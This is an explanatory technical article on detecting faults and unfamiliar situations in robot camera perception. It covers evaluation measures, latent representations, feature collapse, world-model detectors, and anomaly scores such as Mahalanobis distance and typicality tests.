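# Detecting unfamiliar situations in robot perception: when one fault example is enough and when it misleads

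## What the robot has to recognise

Fault detection in robot perception means noticing, usually from camera images, that a robot is in a situation where it should not continue. It matters most for robots that learn by imitation, because a person's demonstrations cover few scenes, mostly ones where everything went well, and the robot will repeat the motion even if the conditions it depends on no longer hold.

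Suppose a robot arm has learned to pick up a peg. A person guided the gripper through the motion once while a camera near the gripper recorded it, and the arm now repeats the motion by itself. On later runs, the peg may be missing or slightly turned, or a human hand may come into view as the gripper descends. *ILeSiA* (Vanc, Franzese and colleagues, 2024) studies this case on a real arm, using a system that pauses the motion and calls a human supervisor when an image looks risky. The paper uses *fault* for any condition that can lead to a failure, and *failure* for the robot's inability to complete the intended action. For example, a missing peg is a fault that leads to a failure when the gripper closes on air. Detection is useful because some time passes between the fault and the failure.

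A fault does not always lead to failure. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) calls a fault a state and a failure an event, and adds that a faulty system may keep working with degraded performance. In the experiments of Vanc and colleagues, the arm could still grasp a slightly rotated peg, but the grasp failed beyond about 30 degrees, an angle that nothing in the image marks. A hand in view fits the definition less neatly, since the arm might well pick up the peg anyway. Vanc and colleagues still count it as a fault, which is sensible if the aim is to protect people as well as the task.

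A fault is *seen* if someone labelled that kind of fault in training, and *novel* otherwise. A hand, for example, is a novel fault until the supervisor labels it, and a seen fault afterwards. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a peg can lie at any angle and the training recordings show only a few angles.

An unfamiliar situation may also be harmless. A new shadow across the workbench, for example, changes many pixels but poses no danger. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) gives other examples: a fly landing on the table, somebody walking past in the background, and stray screws on the bench. Counting such harmless anomalies as normal lowered the true negative rate of the paper's anomaly detector (the share of normal moments at which it raises no alarm) by 23% on a soldering task.

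A familiar image can also show a fault. If the arm's task is to open a small door, a closed door is normal at the start but a failure at the end. Every training recording contains a closed door, so a detector that measures only whether an image is familiar will miss the failure. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, call this a contextual anomaly, an observation that is abnormal only given its time or place. Their example is a mean daily temperature below freezing, which is ordinary in the Antarctic but very odd in the Amazon. To detect the door failure, a detector needs the stage of the task as an input as well as the image.

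### The parts of a detector

The detectors covered here have four parts: a latent vector, a score, labelled examples and a threshold. A network compresses the camera image $x$ into a *latent vector* $z = \phi(x)$, a short list of numbers. Vanc and colleagues compress 4,096 grey pixels to 12 numbers. Compression helps because distances and probability distributions are hard to model in as many dimensions as an image has, as Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*.

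A function then turns the latent vector into a *score* $r = s(z)$, which is higher for more unfamiliar or riskier images. The function is built from *normal data*, which are recordings of fault-free operation. Some detectors also use *labelled examples*. A supervisor marks a frame as risky or safe, and the detector adjusts the score function to fit that label, which also changes the scores of nearby latent vectors to some extent. If $r$ exceeds a *threshold* $\tau$, the robot stops and calls for help.

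A mistake early in this chain is hard to correct later. If the compression discards the peg's angle, neither labels nor a different threshold can recover it.

Ruff and colleagues give the plainest formal version of the unfamiliarity score. Let $p^+(x)$ be the probability density of observations under normal operation. The anomalies are then the set

$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le c\}$$

for some small cut-off $c$. Danger appears nowhere in this definition. Rare things are anomalies and common things are not.

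Unfamiliar input is usually called *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning unlike the model's training data. Sinha and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed definition beyond that, and they separate two ideas that the term tends to conflate. Distributional shift is a difference between whole populations of data, as when engineers train a delivery drone's vision on daytime images and then fly it at night. Functional uncertainty is uncertainty about whether a particular model will be right on a particular input. A model can get a scene wrong even though it belongs to the training distribution, because such scenes seldom appear there. A network can also give a correct output for an input unlike anything in its training set, as Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019) observe in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*. A robot about to close its gripper needs an estimate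 of whether its model is right, but most detectors measure how much the input differs from the training data and use that as a proxy.

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data about an input, while *aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise in the data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is an introduction to the distinction. *Machine Learning* (2025), which compares how physicists and computer scientists use the terms, reports that the common test is whether more information would reduce the uncertainty. If no training image shows the peg at 45 degrees, the uncertainty about grasping it there is epistemic, and ten recordings at that angle would reduce it. If the camera is so grainy that 25 and 35 degrees look alike, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and more recordings from the same camera will not resolve it. A score meant to catch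 novel faults should rise with epistemic uncertainty.

### Measuring a detector on ten cases

Ten pick-up runs, with invented scores, are enough to show the usual measures. The threshold is 0.5.

| Run | What the camera image shows | Fault? | Risk score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peg in place | No | 0.05 | No |
| 2 | Peg in place | No | 0.10 | No |
| 3 | Peg turned 5 degrees | No | 0.20 | No |
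| 4 | Peg turned 15 degrees | No | 0.35 | No |
| 5 | Peg in place, stray screws nearby | No | 0.45 | No |
| 6 | Peg in place, new shadow | No | 0.70 | Yes |
| 7 | Cable caught in the gripper | Yes | 0.40 | No |
| 8 | Peg turned 40 degrees | Yes | 0.60 | Yes |
| 9 | Hand in view | Yes | 0.85 | Yes |
| 10 | Peg missing | Yes | 0.95 | Yes |

*Recall* is the share of faults that raise an alarm, here three of four, or 75%. The *miss rate* is the share of faults that don't, here 25%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of fault-free cases that raise an alarm. Here only the shadow does, one case of six, or about 17%.

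These figures all change with the threshold. At 0.38, every fault raises an alarm, but so do the stray screws, and the false alarm rate doubles to 33%. At 0.75, there are no false alarms, but recall falls from 75% to 50%.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, compares detectors without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold is lowered, and the area under it equals the probability that a random fault scores higher than a random normal case. The table has four faults and six normal runs, which make 24 pairs. The missing peg and the hand each score higher than all six normal runs, the badly turned peg scores higher than five, and the caught cable scores higher than four. The fault therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting. A high AUROC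 does not guarantee that the threshold in use is sensible.

The best anomaly score that Rolland and colleagues tested reached 0.867 on recordings of a robot soldering and 0.705 on BotFails, their collection of ten varied household and industrial tasks. Papers differ in which class they count as "positive", so readers should check this before comparing results. Rolland and colleagues count the anomaly or failure as positive, so their true positive rate is recall. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the opposite convention, with normal cases as the positives. Ten cases are also very few, since one more missed fault would lower recall from 75% to 50%, and a robot in daily use meets far fewer faults than four in ten.

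### Why labelled faults are scarce

Faults are hard to collect and label in large numbers, partly because a working robot seldom fails. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) finds that robot datasets are heavily skewed towards successful expert demonstrations, and that their makers frequently discard failed and near-failed runs or label them only coarsely. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) reports that, among the datasets that do contain failures, the real ones are small and the simulated ones unrealistic.

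Some researchers now generate the missing failure data. *FailureGen* (2026) describes a method, developed for a two-armed robot that handles reels of electronic components, that transfers the motion of a failed run into the recording of a successful one. The method produced 75 synthetic failure clips from 23 recorded failures, but six of the clips showed a different failure from the one intended. The effort spent on only 75 clips suggests that recordings of real failures are scarce.

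Some faults, such as a missing peg, are easy to stage by hand. Others are hazardous, since a dropped load may break equipment and a hand in the path of a moving arm puts a person at risk. Somebody also usually has to reset the scene after every failed run. Even when the robot does the resetting, a classifier can need many runs, and Rolland and colleagues cite one failure classifier that needed around 2,000 trajectories.

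Even with unlimited money and time, nobody could collect examples of every fault, because the list of possible faults is endless. A hundred pictures of an empty peg hole, for example, contain no information about tangled cables. The faults that Ye and colleagues name include perception errors, bad localisation, slipping objects, excessive contact force and small errors that build up over a long task. Ruff and colleagues note more generally that labelled anomalies, where they exist at all, are usually too few to characterise every way of being abnormal.

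### Modelling the normal or classifying the known

One of the two classical approaches to this scarcity is one-class modelling, which uses only normal data and treats any large enough deviation as an anomaly. Ruff and colleagues describe it as the predominant approach in anomaly detection generally, and Rolland and colleagues argue that it suits imitation learning especially well because the demonstrations already define what is normal. Its great advantage is that nobody has to anticipate the fault, so the hand raises the anomaly score because no normal recording contains one.

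A shadow also raises a one-class model's anomaly score, while a closed door at the end of the task may not. One-class models also struggle when normal operation varies a lot, because normal cases can then differ from each other as much as they differ from a fault. A peg at 25 degrees and a peg at 35 degrees are close together in any reasonable latent space, yet only one of them is a fault. What counts as normal can also change over time, and new lighting or a camera from another manufacturer can suddenly turn ordinary scenes into anomalies.

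The alternative is to train a classifier on normal cases and known faults together. A classifier can learn which differences matter to the task. Given enough examples, it will disregard shadows, and it can draw a line at 30 degrees if the labels put it there. It is weak on faults that nobody labelled, because training fixes the boundary between "normal" and "fault" only where there are examples on both sides. Elsewhere the boundary's position is more or less accidental, so the image of a hand could be classed as either. The classifier's confidence doesn't give a warning, because such models can assign inputs from unknown classes to a known class with high confidence, as Yang and colleagues describe. The small neural-network classifier that Vanc and colleagues used as a baseline was right on more than 90% of test samples for seen faults, but on only 28% to 52% for novel ones, depending on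 the task.

Robotics researchers adopted the one-class approach early. In 2000 Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro, in *A Real-Time Novelty Detector For A Mobile Robot*, sent a wheeled robot along university corridors and, every 10 cm, fed the readings of its 16 sonar sensors to a grid of 100 artificial neurons. Each reading activated the best-matching neuron, whose output weakened with repetition and recovered slowly with disuse. After several passes the corridor produced hardly any response. When the experimenters opened a door, it registered as novel at first, but the response faded over three trials, while the closed door, once familiar, became novel again. The filter measured only familiarity, and neither state of the door was a fault. Cameras and deep networks followed in the 2010s. As Chen and colleagues describe it, Richter and Roy (2017) trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses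 an image and then rebuilds it) on hallway images from a model race car, and flagged any image whose rebuilding error was above the 99th percentile of the training errors. Chen and colleagues doubted that this would work on real roads, where clouds and shop signs vary without mattering to the steering. They first reduced each image to a saliency map, the pixels that contributed most to the driving network's output, and only then applied the autoencoder. Trained on outdoor road images, their detector marked all 500 test images from an indoor track as novel, though this was an easy test because a public road and an indoor track differ in so many ways. Their doubt about plain autoencoders seems justified, since the one that Rolland and colleagues tried on BotFails scored an AUROC of 0.499, which is about chance level.

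These detectors model normal data and have not learned from any labelled faults. A supervisor who presses a button to stop the arm because the peg is missing provides one labelled fault, and Vanc and colleagues claim that a single example of each new fault is enough for reliable detection. If the label changes the score of that frame only, it is nearly useless, because the robot will never see exactly the same frame again. But a label that affects too much of the latent space will make the arm start refusing pegs it could have picked up.

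## From camera image to latent vector

How far a label's effect spreads depends on which frames count as near, and raw pixels are a poor measure of nearness. A small shift of the camera can change most of the 4,096 pixels in an image without changing anything about the task, whereas turning the peg by 40 degrees may change only a few dozen. Pixel distance would then rate the image of the badly turned peg as more familiar than the image from the shifted camera. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) therefore measure distances between a network's outputs instead of between raw images.

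The network that turns a camera image into a latent vector keeps the information that lowered its training loss. Robot detectors take their latent vectors from an autoencoder trained on the robot's own video, a network pretrained on general images, the robot's policy, or a *world model*, which is a network that predicts what comes next. Engineers usually train these networks for purposes other than finding faults, so a fault that doesn't matter for the network's purpose can be missing from the latent vector.

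### An autoencoder trained on the robot's own video

An autoencoder pairs the encoder $\phi$, which produces the latent vector $z$, with a decoder $\psi$, which turns $z$ back into an image $\hat{x} = \psi(z)$. Training adjusts both to make the reconstruction loss small, commonly the mean squared difference over the $N$ pixels:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

This training needs no labels. Twelve numbers cannot hold a copy of 4,096 pixels, so training makes them encode whatever reduces the error most across the recordings. With a camera mounted near the gripper, that is likely to be the changing view as the arm moves, followed by large objects such as the door.

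Suppose, as an invented example, that brightness runs from 0 to 1 and that turning the peg by 40 degrees changes 50 pixels by 0.5 each. A decoder that always draws the peg straight then has a loss of $50 \times 0.25 / 4096$, or about 0.003, on the turned peg. If it instead draws a grey smear halfway between the two positions, each of the 50 pixels is off by only 0.25, and the loss is about 0.0008 whichever way the peg lies. An error of 0.03 in the brightness of the whole image gives a slightly higher loss, 0.0009. Correcting a barely visible lighting error therefore reduces the loss more than recording the peg's angle, even though the angle decides whether the grasp succeeds.

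Vanc and colleagues tried latent vectors of 8 to 64 numbers. They found that vectors of 12 or more numbers could reconstruct fault events over sequences of up to 700 frames, but that small vectors, such as those with 12, often blurred the rotation of the peg. Vectors of 48 or 64 numbers captured more angles, though not the whole range. The door was easier because only two of its states matter, and a moderate-sized vector was enough to tell them apart.

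The latent vector may still encode the peg's angle even when the reconstruction is blurred. The evidence is a single staged demonstration in which the experimenters turned the peg with an invisible thread. The risk score rose with the angle and triggered the alarm once the rotation exceeded 30 degrees. In another run, the decoder left out a peg that was in place, and the detector raised a false alarm. Vanc and colleagues suggest catching such frames by their unusually high reconstruction loss and fine-tuning the autoencoder on new images after each run. Fine-tuning also changes the latent vectors of earlier frames, so the risk model then needs refitting too.

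Longer codes preserved the peg's angle best, but they caused trouble in the next stage. Vanc and colleagues compute risk with a *Gaussian process* (GP), a regression model that gives each prediction a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation grows with distance from the training points, at a rate that depends on the *length scale*, the distance over which the GP treats two inputs as similar. With more than 16 latent numbers, the fitted length scales became so short that the GP was highly uncertain even about images closely resembling its training data, so it could no longer recognise a normal scene. Vanc and colleagues settled on 12. They describe both effects in words and give no accuracy for each length, so it is hard to know how much better or worse a code of 16 would have been.

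The autoencoder's training set included the seen faults but none of the recordings with hands or tangled cables. A detector can therefore detect a hand only if the encoder happens to place it away from the normal frames.

### A network pretrained on general images

One can use a pretrained network instead of training an encoder on a few robot recordings. Vanc and colleagues tried ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They enlarged the grey images to ResNet-50's input size, took 256 numbers from one of its earlier blocks or 512 from a later one, and fed these to their baseline, a small neural-network classifier. On seen faults, the classifier performed about as well with these numbers as with the autoencoder's 12-number code.

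Features from the earlier block worked best for simple visual faults, such as a cable held by the gripper, and those from the later block worked best for faults of meaning, such as a closed door that should be open. This fits how image classifiers generally work, with early layers responding to edges and textures and later layers to whole objects. It also suggests that a classifier's last layers may not preserve a peg's angle, since a peg at 40 degrees is still classified as a peg.

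Vanc and colleagues report this comparison only for seen faults and only with the neural-network classifier, so it does not show whether ResNet-50 features would help a GP detect a hand. With 256 numbers as input, their GP might well have been uncertain about everything.

Pretraining did help a different GP-based detector. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) trained networks to classify CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and tested whether they detected images from five other datasets. The GP-based detector scored 80.0 out of 100 without pretraining and 90.2 after pretraining on ImageNet. Pretraining on only a tenth of CIFAR-100 lowered the score to 72.4. Training an encoder on a robot's first few recordings may also hurt detection, although a fixed camera path over one workbench contains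 far less variety than CIFAR-100.

### Feature collapse

Suppose the encoder maps two different images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, to the same latent vector. Then

$$\phi(x_1) = \phi(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; s(\phi(x_1)) = s(\phi(x_2))$$

for every score function $s$. If one image shows a fault and the other doesn't, no score computed from the latent vector can separate them, and a risky label on one is also a risky label on the other. Researchers call this *feature collapse*. Once familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap in this way, detection is impossible in principle, as *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks* (2024) puts it.

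According to *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024), collapse happens because nothing in ordinary training penalizes it. A network trained to separate two classes learns the features on which those classes differ, and an unrelated object also has some value on those features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate this with two clouds of points in a plane, one for each class. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, which put a marked point from an unrelated area on top of the training data.

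Training a GP and its encoder together can make matters worse. Once the model fits its labels, the training loss still contains the term $\log\det(K + \sigma^2 I)$, where $K$ holds the similarities between the training points' features and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. For two training points with similarity $k$, the determinant is

$$(1+\sigma^2)^2 - k^2$$

which shrinks as $k$ approaches 1. The encoder can therefore lower the loss simply by moving features closer together. Vanc and colleagues avoid this particular route to collapse because they train the autoencoder separately from the GP.

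The effect on detection can be large. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained GP-based classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, and then showed them pictures of house numbers. One classifier labelled 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 0.498. With a constraint against collapse, the AUROC was 0.959, though some of the gain may come from the constrained version's different network architecture. A second GP method improved less, from 0.876 to 0.958.

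The high accuracy did not reveal the problem. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) shows the same thing with networks that perform equally well although one has collapsed features. Good results on seen faults are therefore weak evidence that a robot's encoder will separate a novel fault from normal scenes.

The constraint that van Amersfoort and colleagues used is called *bi-Lipschitz*. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) writes it as two bounds, which in the notation used here are

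$$L_1\, d(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; \|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\| \;\le\; L_2\, d(x_1,x_2)$$

where $d$ is a distance between inputs. The lower bound keeps distinct inputs apart, and the upper bound stops tiny disturbances such as pixel noise from moving the latent vector far. In practice, designers approximate the lower bound with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and the upper bound with a limit on how much each layer can stretch its input.

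The lower bound is only as useful as the distance $d$ it is based on. If $d$ measures pixel differences, a turned peg is very close to a straight one, so the bound allows their latent vectors to be very close too. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* calls for a distance in meaning, which is the right requirement but leaves open how to measure that distance.

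Charpentier and colleagues also found that the constraint reduced collapse and helped detection on simple image sets, but brought no significant gain on harder ones and made the classifiers worse on shifted versions of familiar images. Forcing a digit classifier to keep colour, for example, lowered its accuracy on coloured digits. A robot encoder that must keep every visible difference will also keep shadows. Adding a reconstruction loss to the classifier did not prevent collapse, and some features still vanished completely. That result does not carry over directly to a plain autoencoder, but the peg example shows how a plain autoencoder can also lose a feature.

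Researchers also disagree on how short a code should be. Van Amersfoort and colleagues criticise an earlier GP method for reducing its features to 25 numbers, which they say raises the risk of collapse, and they run their own GP on 640. The limit of 16 that Vanc and colleagues found therefore probably comes from their setup, where they fit a GP to a finished code using a few thousand frames, rather than from GPs in general.

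### The policy's own activations

A learned policy also compresses the camera image when choosing an action. In a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a policy that maps images and an instruction to actions, a detector can use the internal activations as a latent vector with almost no extra computation, since the robot computes them anyway. These activations should keep whatever helped the policy imitate its demonstrations. If the demonstrators turned the gripper to match the peg, the activations will probably encode the peg's angle, but they may not encode a hand in the image because no demonstrated action depended on one.

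*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors that use such activations on three sets of simulated tasks. Successful runs averaged about 250 steps in LIBERO-Long (tabletop tasks), 1,500 in ManiSkill-Long (which includes stacking six cubes) and 8,600 in BEHAVIOR-1K (household chores done by a mobile robot). One detector, SAFE, learns from both successful and failed runs. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.61 when it scored each step separately. A version with memory of earlier steps reached 0.72 to 0.91 from the same activations, so much of the usable information seems to lie in how the latent vector changes over a run.

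Using the policy's activations also ties the detector to that policy. A new policy has different activations, and some policies run as closed systems that don't expose them.

### The latent state of a world model

A world model learns to predict the next latent state from the current one, and perhaps from the robot's actions. It needs to keep information that is predictable and useful for prediction, such as the motion of the arm and whatever it is holding, but may discard details that change at random or never affect what follows. A detector can compare the prediction with what the camera then records. This differs from checking whether a single image looks familiar.

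Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, applied this to a robot that reads industrial gauges. They trained two small world models on latents from Nvidia's Cosmos Tokenizer, a pretrained video autoencoder whose weights they left unchanged. One model learned from 14 videos of successful inspections, the other from 14 videos of known failures, such as a gauge hidden behind equipment or seen at a bad angle. A video that neither model predicts well counts as unfamiliar.

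The test set had 45 successes, 37 known failures and 53 unfamiliar cases with glare, shadow or blur. The detector used the error in predicting the next latent state. With each threshold at the 90th percentile of earlier scores, it correctly identified about 91% of each class. Raising the thresholds to the 95th percentile reduced this to 76% for successes and 77% for unfamiliar cases. Halving the image resolution did not reduce accuracy at the 90th percentile, so the detector apparently did not depend on fine detail.

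Reconstruction error did far worse on the same videos, with 40% to 49% correct. Ho and colleagues explain that Cosmos was built to reconstruct video and reconstructs it accurately even when the inspection fails, which leaves little error to detect. An autoencoder can therefore be unsuitable because it reproduces the faults, as Cosmos does, or because it leaves out normal objects, as the small one did in the peg experiment.

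At the 95% setting, the latent prediction error method classified situations about two to three and a half seconds before a human observer did, on average. But on a real Boston Dynamics Spot, one classification took around three minutes, mostly because the robot had to send its images to an external computer.

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied a two-armed robot that a technician steered remotely as it handled cables in a data centre. Their world model has only 569,700 trainable parameters because it also works on latents from the frozen Cosmos Tokenizer. It was trained on normal runs, and its input is a short history of images from the two gripper cameras, joint readings and motor commands. It predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the next latent state, and the average standard deviation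 is the anomaly score.

This score classified 92.0% of test runs correctly, against 61.0% for the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on normal data. The autoencoder flagged only 45.8% of the failures, most of which were dropped cables. A thin cable, like the peg, covers few pixels. Ward and colleagues suspect that their model's main advantage is its use of history. But the test set contained only 7 normal runs and 9 failures, so a single failed run changes the failure detection rate by 11 percentage points. The paper claims a 3.8-point lead in failure detection over the next-best method, a model of the density of normal latents, but that is only about a third of one run. The gap to the autoencoder is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

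In one recording, the uncertainty rose while the grippers still visibly held the cable, before it fell. It also rose during three abandoned attempts to grasp a cable, which were rare in the training data but were not failures. In a separate simulation of a robot pushing a T-shaped block, the score generally increased when the experimenters reduced the block's friction or changed its colour. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that harmless visual changes, such as a new background colour, may cause false alarms.

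Zhang and colleagues' detector includes the robot's planned action in the latent vector. An object resting on the table is normal before a grasp, but after the command to lift, it shows that the grasp missed. The system uses the visual encoder of V-JEPA 2, a pretrained video model, and keeps it frozen. It trains a predictor that takes the current latent state and the planned actions and outputs 1,408 numbers describing the expected next state. A second network takes these predictions for the run so far and outputs a failure score. This network learns from far more than one example, using whole runs labelled only as success or failure and drawn from 319 to 500 runs per task set.

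The table gives the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones in the three sets of simulated tasks.

| Source of the latent vector | LIBERO-Long | ManiSkill-Long | BEHAVIOR-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy activations (best of four detectors) | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| World-model video latents, after Ho and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| World-model latents with planned actions, Zhang and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

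The policy's activations did about as well as the action-conditioned world model on the shorter tasks, and the world model had a modest lead only on the longest. The rows also differ in training data as well as latent vectors, because the detector adapted from Ho and colleagues learned only from successful runs. A comparison between world models has the same problem. V-JEPA 2 features reached 0.89 on LIBERO-Long and Cosmos features reached 0.84, a gap that Zhang and colleagues attribute to Cosmos using capacity on pixel detail. But they averaged the Cosmos features down to 16 numbers, compared with 1,408 for V-JEPA 2, and that alone might explain the gap.

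On real robot arms, the AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.93 across four policies. A version that scored each step separately was again close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.59. Because the detector needs only images and planned actions, it can in principle monitor a policy it was not trained on. Between the policies $\pi_{0.5}$ and ACT, this worked in only one direction. A detector trained on runs of $\pi_{0.5}$ reached 0.94 on ACT, while one trained on ACT reached only 0.56 on $\pi_{0.5}$. Zhang and colleagues suggest that $\pi_{0.5}$ sometimes misses an object, picks up the next one and then returns for the first. ACT seldom recovers in this way, so a detector trained only on ACT may classify the recovery as a failure.

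## Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

A one-class detector can score an input by how badly a network reconstructs it, how far its latent vector lies from earlier ones, how improbable it is, or how much several networks disagree about it.

### Reconstruction error

The simplest score is the autoencoder's loss $L(x)$ on the new image. This score fails if the autoencoder reproduces faults accurately, as Cosmos did, or leaves out a normal object such as the peg.

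Reconstruction error also depends on how hard a scene is to reconstruct. In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) tested it on a robot that navigates by camera. The score tended to miss blocked paths with few visual features, presumably because a plain surface is easy to reconstruct. Fine texture in harmless scenes raised the error and caused false alarms.

Changing the score helped even when the network stayed the same. Wang and Loo's team used a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for every latent number, and whose training keeps these close to a standard normal distribution. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far an image's code departs from that distribution:

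$$s_{\mathrm{KL}}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \ln \sigma_j^2 - 1\right)$$

A latent number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the score, and one with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 adds 4.5. With identical weights, the KL score detected failures much better than reconstruction error. Wang and colleagues suggest that the latent vector contains less irrelevant detail than a redrawn image. But training does not force an unfamiliar image away from the standard normal distribution, so feature collapse can make this score fail too.

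### Distances in latent space

A detector can also compare a new latent vector with the stored vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of normal frames. The nearest-neighbour score is

$$s_{\mathrm{NN}}(z) = \min_i \|z - z_i\|$$

Some versions use the distance to the tenth-nearest frame instead, so that one odd frame in the normal data cannot make inputs near it look familiar. The score requires no assumptions about the shape of the normal data, but the robot has to store the data and search them at every step. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested a version called PCA-kmeans that needs less storage and computation because it compresses the vectors further and keeps only 64 cluster centres.

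Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, which is a poor fit for latent vectors. One latent number may vary widely during a normal run because it follows the motion of the arm, while another hardly changes because it reflects whether the peg is in place. The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this:

$$s_{\mathrm{M}}(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the normal latent vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the vectors varies and how the numbers vary together. If the numbers vary independently, the formula divides each number's deviation from the mean by that number's standard deviation before combining the results.

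Suppose a latent vector has two independent components with mean zero and variances 4 and 0.04. The point $(2, 0)$ then has a Mahalanobis distance of $\sqrt{2^2/4} = 1$, and the point $(0, 1)$ has a distance of $\sqrt{1^2/0.04} = 5$. The first point has the smaller Mahalanobis distance even though its Euclidean distance from the mean is 2 and the second point's is 1. This is because normal runs often vary by 2 units along the first axis, while 1 unit along the second axis is five standard deviations.

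The Mahalanobis distance summarises all normal data with one mean and one covariance matrix. If the door is closed in half of the normal frames and open in the other half, the latent vectors form two clusters, and the mean lies between them, where there are no normal frames. A door stuck half open could then get a lower score than either normal state.

The covariance matrix also takes a lot of data to estimate. It has 78 distinct variances and covariances for a code of 12 numbers, and nearly a million for a code of 1,408. If there are fewer frames than latent numbers, $\Sigma$ has no inverse. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) adds a small constant to each variance to keep the calculation stable.

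### Why an unfamiliar image can have a high likelihood

A *normalising flow* learns the shape of the normal data instead of assuming an ellipse. It is an invertible network $f$ that turns normal data into noise with a standard normal distribution. Because the network is invertible, the density of any input follows from the density of its noise vector:

$$\log p(z) = \log \mathcal{N}(f(z); 0, I) + \log \left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right|$$

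The first term depends on how close the noise vector is to zero, and the second corrects for how much the network stretches the space around $z$. The unfamiliarity score is $-\log p(z)$, where the input $z$ can be an image or a latent vector.

A model can assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, contrary to what one would expect. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues reported that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images. A detector that flagged low likelihoods would have rated the CIFAR-10 test images as less familiar than the house numbers.

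This happens because samples can almost never fall near the point of highest density. For example, a vector $z$ of 100 independent standard normal numbers has a squared length that averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, so nearly all such vectors lie in a thin shell about 10 units from the centre. The log density at $z$ is $-\frac{1}{2}\|z\|^2$ plus a constant, so a vector of 100 zeros has a density about $e^{50}$, or $5 \times 10^{21}$, times that of an ordinary sample. Yet samples almost never fall near the centre, because the region around it is too small.

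Something similar happens with images. House-number pictures vary less in brightness than CIFAR-10 photographs but have a similar average, so they lie nearer the centre of the data than most of the photographs do. Nalisnick and colleagues explained it roughly this way. A robot's blank or blurred camera image might get a high likelihood for the same reason.

One solution is to test whether an input is *typical* instead of whether it is probable. The detector computes a statistic $\gamma$ of the input, such as the squared length above, and measures how far it is from its usual value $\hat\gamma$ in the training data. An ordinary sample's squared length differs from 100 by about 14, while the zero vector's differs by 100, so the zero vector stands out clearly.

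Such statistics vary a lot between individual normal inputs, so typicality tests work best on groups of inputs known to belong together. In 2024 Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, in *Typicality-based point OOD detection with contrastive learning*, adapted the idea to single images. They group each test image with its nearest neighbours in latent space, ten images in all, and compute

$$D(z) = \min_i \sum_{d}\sum_{l=1}^{10} \left(\frac{m_{d,i}(z_l) - \mu_{d,i}}{\sigma_{d,i}}\right)^2$$

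Here $m_{d,i}(z_l)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance of group member $l$ from class $i$ along a single axis $d$, and $\mu_{d,i}$ and $\sigma_{d,i}$ are the mean and standard deviation of $m_{d,i}$ in the training data. An image can therefore score highly if it lies too close to the centre or too far from it.

The choice of latent features affected the results more than the choice of scoring formula. Keshtmand and colleagues used contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. With these features, the typicality score separated CIFAR-100 photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.898, compared with 0.473 using features from an ordinary classifier. On the contrastive features, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.818 and the nearest-neighbour distance 0.828.

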